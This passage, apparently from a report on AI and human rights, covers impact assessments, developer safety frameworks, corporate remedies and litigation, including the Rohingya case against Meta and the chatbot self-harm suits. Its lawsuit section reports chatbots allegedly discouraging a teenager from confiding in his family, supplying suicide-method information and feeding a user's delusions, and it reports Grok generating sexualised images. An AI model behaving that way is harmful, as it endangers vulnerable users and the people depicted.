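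HUDERIA's main weakness is that every part of it is optional. It is not binding, and users may skip elements or decide not to consult stakeholders. A state could therefore say it uses HUDERIA while leaving out the parts that would cause it the most trouble. When the Council of Europe published the text in April 2026, it had not yet written the detailed materials on stakeholder engagement.

### The Dutch and Canadian assessments

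Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch assessment, known as IAMA, for the interior ministry in 2021, after the SyRI judgment and the childcare benefits scandal. A team from the public body discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the results. If the algorithm affects a fundamental right, the team then works through seven steps. It identifies the right and the relevant law, judges how serious the interference is, and states the aim. Next, it asks whether the algorithm would achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

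The Hague judges asked much the same questions about SyRI. If the ministry had answered them in 2014, it would have had to explain why it was profiling whole neighbourhoods. In 2022 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to require the assessment before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people, but the motion did not itself create a legal duty.

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use a new system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. An outside expert must review systems at level II or above, and a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

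Taking precautions can exempt a department from having a human make the final decision. Suppose a department's answers come to 58% of the maximum risk score, which is within level III (51% to 75%). If it also earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consulting people and testing for bias, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The score falls to about 49%, which is level II, where a human final decision is not required. The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but a claimant who would lose her home after a wrong refusal loses just as much when the department has prepared well, and she may no longer have a person deciding her case.

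Canada's system is still better than the others at showing the public what the government does, but its coverage looks thin. In April 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues published a register of 303 automated tools in use across Canadian government, when departments had published only about twenty assessments. Many of those tools did not need an assessment because they play no part in decisions about individuals or are too old. The gap therefore shows how much government AI the rules don't cover, but it doesn't prove that departments broke them.

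### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers of the most capable models publish *safety frameworks*, which set out how they will test for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm to the girls in Tennessee falls far below that threshold, although a human rights assessment would place sexual images of children among its highest priorities.

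*System cards*, which developers publish when they release a model, often report how the model handles requests for sexual content involving minors, how it treats different groups, and whether it gives dangerous advice. These tests overlap with human rights concerns, but they measure the model's answers to prompts that the developer chose. They seldom examine who would be harmed by a wrong answer, and developers seldom consult those people.

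Safety frameworks have one advantage over human rights assessments, which usually end in recommendations that the company can accept or ignore. Under a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to hold back a model or add safeguards if the model crosses a certain threshold. A developer could combine the two by deciding, for example, not to launch a photo editor if testers can make it undress a real person in more than a set share of attempts.

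In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories to the safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they largely decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic. One developer could therefore assess large-scale discrimination thoroughly while another doesn't assess it at all.

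According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report interpreting one of the code's commitments, developers must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not require any of this for a threat to people's rights that the developer decides is not systemic.

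### What BSR found across the value chain

BSR's 2025 study of generative AI is unusual because it assesses a whole value chain and because BSR published it in full. The researchers read existing work, interviewed people from each part of the industry along with academics and civil society groups, and drew on confidential assessments BSR had done for companies. They grouped the risks into discrimination; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought.

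The study could not rank those risks with much precision. So many people use generative AI that the number affected is almost always large, but how badly a harm hurts someone, and whether anyone can repair it, depends on the case. The study also set likelihood aside as uninformative for an entire industry, adding that bad actors are certain to try to exploit the technology. This is reasonable given its very broad scope, but a particular company can't use the study to decide what to fix first.

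The study is more useful on how harm passes from one company to the next. If a data supplier includes personal information in a dataset, a chatbot may reveal it much later. Retraining a model is expensive, so BSR wants developers to influence how their suppliers collect, document and label data from the start. Developers of the underlying models have a different problem, because a general safeguard that prevents harm in one app may block a legitimate use in another.

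App developers may need information about the model that they cannot get without a direct relationship with the company that built it. The further a deployer is from the app's developer, the harder it is to report abuse. BSR recommends that companies set up channels for telling each other about such problems. A school that found students misusing an image app could then get a warning to the model's developer without working out who that was.

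### An assessment that shaped a product

In 2019 Google was preparing to sell a tool that recognises celebrities in video, and it hired BSR to assess the tool's effects on human rights. A film archive could use the tool to label old footage, but the same technique can identify an activist at a protest. Google limited the tool to approved customers, mostly media companies, and did not let them add faces. The tool recognised only people whose work voluntarily puts them in the public eye, and those people could opt out.

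Google said that BSR's findings had shaped both what the tool could do and the rules for using it, and BSR published a summary. This is good evidence that an assessment can affect a product, although only Google knows what it would have done otherwise. Conditions were also favourable, because the tool had one main purpose, Google could restrict its customers, and the assessment came before the launch. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can usually assess it before launch but lacks the other two advantages.

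### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

Critics object that companies pay for their own assessments. BSR is a network of companies whose members include more than 100 of the largest technology firms, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. An assessor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. The usual reply is that outsiders can't assess a product without the company's data and staff, and that the UNGPs make assessment the company's job anyway. A state could have a regulator choose the assessor and bill the company.

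Who controls the scope and publication of an assessment may matter more than who pays for it. In 2022, Meta published only a summary of an assessment of its role in India. The assessors heard allegations that Meta's content moderation was politically biased but did not examine whether these were true. Rights groups had wanted an answer to that question, and without the full report they could not see what else it left out. BSR acknowledges that companies have published few full assessments of AI, which also prevents assessors from learning from one another.

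### Whether the people affected have a say

The final text of Article 27 does not give outside bodies, such as equality bodies, six weeks to comment, although Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) describe it that way in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. The European Parliament had proposed that step in 2023. BSR's study relied more on experts and civil society groups than on people who had suffered harm. The UNGPs allow such substitutes where direct consultation isn't possible, which is often the case for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But a company that sells scheduling software to a warehouse could consult the workers directly.

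Amsterdam did consult the people affected. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair. A council representing welfare recipients opposed it. The city corrected a bias against applicants from migrant backgrounds and tested the model on real applications in 2023. The model then showed a different bias, against women and Dutch nationals, and worked no better than caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

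The recipients had not predicted that particular bias, but they had objected to treating applicants as suspects, a problem that no adjustment to the data could have fixed. HUDERIA's zero questions are meant to draw out objections like this one, and listening to it would have saved the city the cost of the pilot.

### Whether assessments change decisions

Amsterdam's testing ended a project and BSR's work on face recognition narrowed a product, so assessments sometimes matter. It is hard to say how often, because companies seldom announce products they abandoned or publish assessments they ignored, which hides some successes as well as failures. Timing also matters. Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar appeared in 2018, after the worst of the violence, and could only help with what came next.

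A legal duty to assess harm can also give people more grounds to win in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force's data protection impact assessment had wrongly assumed that scanning crowds did not infringe the right to private life. The force had also done too little to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

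That depends on a law that requires an adequate assessment and on claimants being able to see it. Article 27 only partly meets these conditions. A person refused a loan may never see the bank's assessment, though the regulator will have its results.

### Assessing a model before anyone uses it

A developer has to start its impact assessment before it knows its customers. Ferrigno and colleagues propose a "what-if" analysis, in which the developer lists broad scenarios and divides each into more specific ones. Law enforcement, for example, is divided into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence. For each specific scenario, the developer asks which laws the use might break and which rights it might harm.

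Ten broad uses, ten affected groups and the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights give 3,000 combinations, before any are divided into narrower scenarios. A developer therefore has to use severity to decide which to examine closely. The OECD similarly suggests that companies with many AI systems complete a short questionnaire for each, then study in detail any that show signs of high risk.

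Ferrigno and colleagues treat an assessment's conclusions as *defeasible*, meaning they hold until new information overturns them. A developer might conclude that a photo editor respects privacy because people edit their own pictures, but that conclusion fails once users can upload pictures of somebody else. The proposal is a conceptual framework with no working tool yet, but its main idea is sensible because a developer's first assessment can only be provisional.

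Even so, before release a developer knows what data it used and how its suppliers treat the people who label it. It can test what the model can do and in which languages the safeguards work, and it can look up how people have abused similar products. According to the OECD, numerous reports of such abuse are one sign that a harm is foreseeable. The developer can't know how many people will misuse the model, or what an error would mean to a claimant at a particular welfare office.

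The deployer has to supply that knowledge. Under Article 27, a deployer may in similar cases rely on an assessment the provider has already done, which gives developers a reason to do good ones. But a welfare office may copy the developer's answers without checking whether its own claimants resemble the people the developer had in mind.

A developer that runs its own model can also reassess it once real requests arrive, and decide before launch what findings would make it withdraw a feature. The best time to look is soon after launch, because abuse can spread quickly. At the average rate of Grok's nine-day surge on X, a review on the third day would have found about 600,000 sexualised images of women.

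## Remedy: who must repair the harm

A review on the third day of Grok's surge might have prevented most of the images, but the women in those already made would still need someone to repair the harm.

### Who owes a remedy

Under UN Guiding Principle 22, a company should repair a harm it caused or contributed to, either by providing the remedy itself or by co-operating in one through a legitimate process. It need not repair a harm to which it is only linked. The OECD asks a little more of linked companies in its 2026 guidance on AI, which says they should press the business partner responsible for the harm to provide a remedy.

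The OECD aims to put people back where they would be if the harm had never happened. Remedies can include money, medical care, an apology and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Nobody can fully undo the harm to a girl whose classmate has circulated a fake nude of her, but the companies involved could delete the pictures, block new copies, pay for counselling and change the model so that it refuses similar requests.

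Suppose her counselling and private tuition cost £30,000, the classmate has no money, and the company behind the app has closed. If the model's developer contributed to the harm, she can expect it to pay at least its share. If the developer was only linked to the harm, she can expect nothing from any company, even though the harm and its cost are the same.

Even a company that contributed to the harm has some room to avoid providing a remedy, because under Principle 22 its responsibility begins when it "identifies" its own part in the harm. Under the commentary, a company may identify its part through its own due diligence or by other means, so a court ruling or a regulator's finding should count. A company that disputes the finding can still refuse to provide a remedy, unless national law gives someone the power to compel it.

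### What a victim has to prove

A victim may never learn that a model was involved. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, had a clue because one of his job rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights concluded that remedy depends on telling people about an AI system before and after someone uses it on them.

Proving what the model did is also difficult, because it may answer the same question differently later, and the developer may have replaced it or deleted the records. Keeping every record would create a privacy problem. In 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy, and the order lapsed after a few months.

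The Working Group wants states to shift the burden of proof to the businesses and public authorities that use AI. That seems fair to a welfare office that chose its own model and keeps the files. It is less fair to a dental practice that bought a closed product, because neither the practice nor its patient could show whether there was a fault. It would be fairer to put the burden on whichever company holds the records or chose not to keep them.

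Even good records may not show that the model caused a particular person's loss. In the earlier hiring example, the employer rejected 4,100 women, and 600 of them would have got an interview if women had passed at the same rate as men. If nothing else distinguishes the women, each has about a 15% chance of being one of the 600. A court that requires each woman to prove that the tool more likely than not denied her an interview would reject all 4,100 claims.

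Some legal systems let people claim for a lost chance. If an interview was worth £2,000, each woman would receive about £290, which would not pay a lawyer for a day. Together they would receive £1.2 million, enough to support a lawsuit. This is why the UNGPs list the lack of class actions among the barriers that states should reduce. Discrimination law also helps, because in Britain and the EU, once the figures suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that there was none. Governments can also pay a standard sum instead of assessing each person's loss, as the Dutch state did when it gave €30,000 to parents wronged in the childcare benefits scandal.

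The claimant also has to choose whom to sue, often before seeing the contracts that would show what each company knew. A report to the UN Human Rights Council described remedies under national law as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and said cross-border cases were even harder. If a girl lives in one country, the app maker is in a second and the developer is in a third, she would have to work out which courts would hear her case before anyone considered her complaint.

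Several companies may share liability. Suppose a court values a harm at £100,000 and assigns 50% of it to an employer that has gone bankrupt, 30% to its software vendor and 20% to the model's developer. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from either the vendor or the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. If each company owes only its own share, the victim gets £50,000 because the employer cannot pay.

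The UNGPs expect a contributor to repair only its own part of the damage, so the victim bears the cost of the bankruptcy. Joint liability could make the developer pay five times its share, which is also unfair, but a developer can insure against that risk more easily than a job applicant can. California law combines the two rules in most injury cases: defendants are jointly liable for costs such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and grief.

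### Facebook and the Rohingya

The best-documented attempt to get a remedy from a technology company concerns Facebook, now Meta, and the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove about 750,000 of them into Bangladesh. Soldiers and others had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and a UN fact-finding mission judged the platform's role significant.

Facebook commissioned and paid for BSR's assessment of the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment, published in November 2018, found that for many people in the country, Facebook was the internet. It concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The company accepted this and wrote that "we can and should do more". By then it had hired more reviewers who could read Burmese and had removed the army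 chief's account.

Facebook's admission was about prevention. It did not say that it had contributed to the atrocities, which would have brought it under Principle 22. In *Myanmar* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed substantially to the harm because its algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence, and that the company owed the survivors a remedy.

It is easier to show that Facebook contributed to the 2017 campaign against the Rohingya than that the campaign would not have happened without Facebook. Victim Advocates International (2022), a group that helps victims of international crimes, argued that without the army's posts and Facebook's promotion of them, the campaign "might never have occurred". That would be very hard to prove, given how long the army had persecuted the Rohingya. But contribution requires only that Facebook substantially helped others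 do harm, and the company had ignored repeated warnings. Based on the evidence that Amnesty and the UN mission collected, it probably did contribute.

Refugee groups in the camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh asked Facebook for $1 million for an education project. Amnesty International calculated that this was about 0.002% of Meta's 2021 profits. Facebook treated this claim for repair as a request for charity and refused, replying that it did not directly engage in philanthropic activities.

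On 9 December 2021, 16 Rohingya complained to Ireland's National Contact Point, with help from Victim Advocates International. They accused the company of inadequate due diligence, contributing to the abuses and providing no remedy, and asked it to pay for schools in the camps. According to OECD Watch, they chose this route partly because courts can order only limited remedies, and partly because the children could not wait for long legal proceedings.

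The complaint has taken at least as long. Ireland handed it to the American office in June 2022, and the OECD's *An NGO & a social media company* lists it as in progress nearly five years after the refugees filed it and about nine years after the army attacked.

Two Rohingya women had meanwhile sued in California on behalf of a larger group, seeking more than $150 billion. Their main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the lower court dismissed the suit without mentioning Section 230. On 28 April 2026 the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* that Section 230 barred the claims, even though the women objected to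 Facebook's design as well as the posts.

Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* explains the reasoning. Under earlier decisions, using an algorithm to promote or bury someone else's post counts as publishing it. Two of the three judges thought those decisions had stretched the law too far but considered themselves bound by them. In June, Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta opposed the women's request for the full court to rehear the case.

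The Ninth Circuit still followed the same approach in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), decided on 3 November. A woman said that Instagram's recommendations had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people. The court held that Section 230 barred her trafficking claim, but it revived part of her case, which also included product liability claims. In August, the court had made the immunity slightly less useful to companies in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Under that ruling, a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot appeal immediately, so it faces the cost of continuing towards trial.

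A Rohingya survivor has also asked the US securities regulator to investigate whether Meta misled its investors about the danger, according to Amnesty International UK's *Rohingya survivor demands US regulator investigates Meta's role*. Securities law protects shareholders, so even a successful investigation might bring the refugees nothing.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Section 230 should be a weaker defence for the developer of a chatbot, because the developer's own model generates the text. American families have relied on this argument in lawsuits over the deaths of people who confided in chatbots.

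Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She accused the app's maker, Character Technologies, of designing a dangerous product, failing to warn parents and letting characters have sexual conversations with a child.

Garcia also sued Google. The app's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and in 2024 Google hired them back and licensed their technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped the company cause harm. Google replied that it was a separate company and had never designed or run the app.

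In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claims against Google, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. A developer that only sold access to a standard model could still argue that it played a smaller part.

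In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlements spared the families the strain and risk of a trial, but left open whether a jury would have held the companies liable. The Florida trial had been due in November 2026. The most visible guarantee against repetition came in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations.

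OpenAI faces similar claims as the maker of both the model and the app. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

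OpenAI denies responsibility. It responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. These facts would matter to causation but help OpenAI less on due diligence. If the 377 flags are real, OpenAI's system detected the danger, but the company had no effective way of acting on it.

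Some plaintiffs have sued investors too. The Raines' complaint includes as defendants unnamed investors who allegedly pressed OpenAI to release a model before it was safe. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued Microsoft along with OpenAI. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed the son's delusions and that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests.

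Under the UNGPs, owning part of a company would at most link an investor to the harm. Pressing the company to skip tests would be closer to OHCHR's example of a bank that advises a client to cut costs at the neighbours' expense, which counts as contributing. Showing which of these an investor did would depend on board minutes and emails that only a lawsuit is likely to uncover. By the end of 2025, families and users had brought at least nine such suits against OpenAI, and no jury had decided any of them.

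### The EU Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have an easier route for some of these harms. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's servers, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

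The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning. The company remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software it still controls, such as an update.

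Several of the directive's rules deal with the obstacles described above. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
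- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a chatbot encourages a boy to hurt himself and the developer has deleted its test results. His parents would need the conversations, some evidence that the safeguards probably failed, and a court finding that proof is excessively difficult, but they would not need to explain how the model works.

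The directive also gives victims more companies to claim from than the UNGPs do. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can recover the full amount from either. The companies owe the victim no less because someone misused the product. A developer that took reasonable care, and was therefore only linked to the harm under the UNGPs, could still have to pay if its model was defective. It can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence.

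The directive, however, covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, rule out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The women whom the hiring tool rejected could not claim under it, nor could someone whose benefits a biased model had cut. A girl shown in a fake nude could claim if she developed a recognised illness such as depression, but not for the humiliation alone.

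Developers may also argue that bad advice is information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. But a court has good reason to treat a chatbot's answer differently, because the chatbot generates it for one person and can respond to signs of danger.

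Europeans have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault for the excluded harms. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove, including in discrimination cases. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### How often technology companies answer

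Most people with a complaint never reach a court, and many never get a reply. From 2013 to 2023, the non-profit Business and Human Rights Resource Centre asked more than 300 technology companies to respond to public allegations of human rights abuse. According to its report *Accusations and actions*, they answered 48% of more than 700 requests, a lower rate than in clothing, farming or mining. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023.

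Meta received the most requests, 43, followed by Amazon with 24 and Google with 19. Apple and Telegram together received 24 and answered none. Companies replied to 43% of the allegations about armed conflicts, where the harm is often most severe.

Companies with a human rights policy answered 62% of requests, compared with 36% for companies with no policy, code of conduct or transparency report. The Centre treats this as a reason to adopt policies. The difference may instead reflect that large companies with public relations staff are more likely to have a policy and to answer letters.

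The record shows whether companies replied to allegations, not whether they repaired the harm, so a two-sentence denial counts as a response but quietly compensating someone does not. It also covers only allegations that journalists or campaigners had published. A later count, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Biggest names in tech fail to address systemic harms*, linked 11 large companies to more than 200 allegations of gender-based harm between 2014 and 2024, but it also doesn't show how many people received any remedy. How often technology companies repair harm remains unknown.

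### What complaint channels can deliver

Under the UNGPs, every company should have its own complaint channel or take part in a shared one. Guiding Principle 31 sets eight criteria for such channels. For a photo app's report form, they would mean roughly the following.

| Test | What the person in a fake nude would need |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | A reason to trust that the company cannot bury her complaint |
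| Accessible | A form she can find and use without an account, in her own language |
| Predictable | A stated deadline and a list of possible outcomes |
| Equitable | Access to advice and to the company's records of the image |
| Transparent | News of progress, and published figures on how complaints end |
| Rights-compatible | An outcome that respects her rights, not just the terms of service |
| A source of learning | Changes to the model when similar complaints accumulate |
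| Based on dialogue | A say for people like her in designing the process |

A good channel can be faster and cheaper than going to court. The Working Group cites the consultancy Accenture, which lets staff and outsiders raise concerns about its use of AI. But most report forms pass only one or two of these tests, since they let people flag a picture but tell them little afterwards. Under the commentary to Principle 31, a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. If the two sides can't agree, an independent body should decide. A company also may not use its channel to keep people out of court.

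Meta's Oversight Board is an independent body that Meta funds through a trust. Meta has promised to obey its decisions on whether a post stays up, but the board cannot award compensation. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since May 2026 required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The Act limits the damage but does not make the platform compensate the person for harm already done.

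National Contact Points can sometimes obtain money for victims. After mediation by the Dutch office, Heineken agreed in 2017 to compensate 168 workers who had lost their jobs at its Congolese subsidiary during the civil war. They reportedly received about $1.3 million in total. The payment depended on Heineken's willingness to negotiate. The British office could only criticise Gamma, the spyware company, and the Rohingya have waited years for the same kind of mediation.

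People can also write to the UN's independent experts, such as the Working Group or the special rapporteurs. The experts may send the allegations to the company and the governments concerned, and normally publish their letters and any replies after 60 days. Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures* reports one such complaint, over the alleged human rights effects of OpenAI's contribution to climate change. The experts cannot order OpenAI to pay anyone or even to reply. But a published letter can help later claimants, because a company that has received one will struggle to argue that it did not know of the risk.
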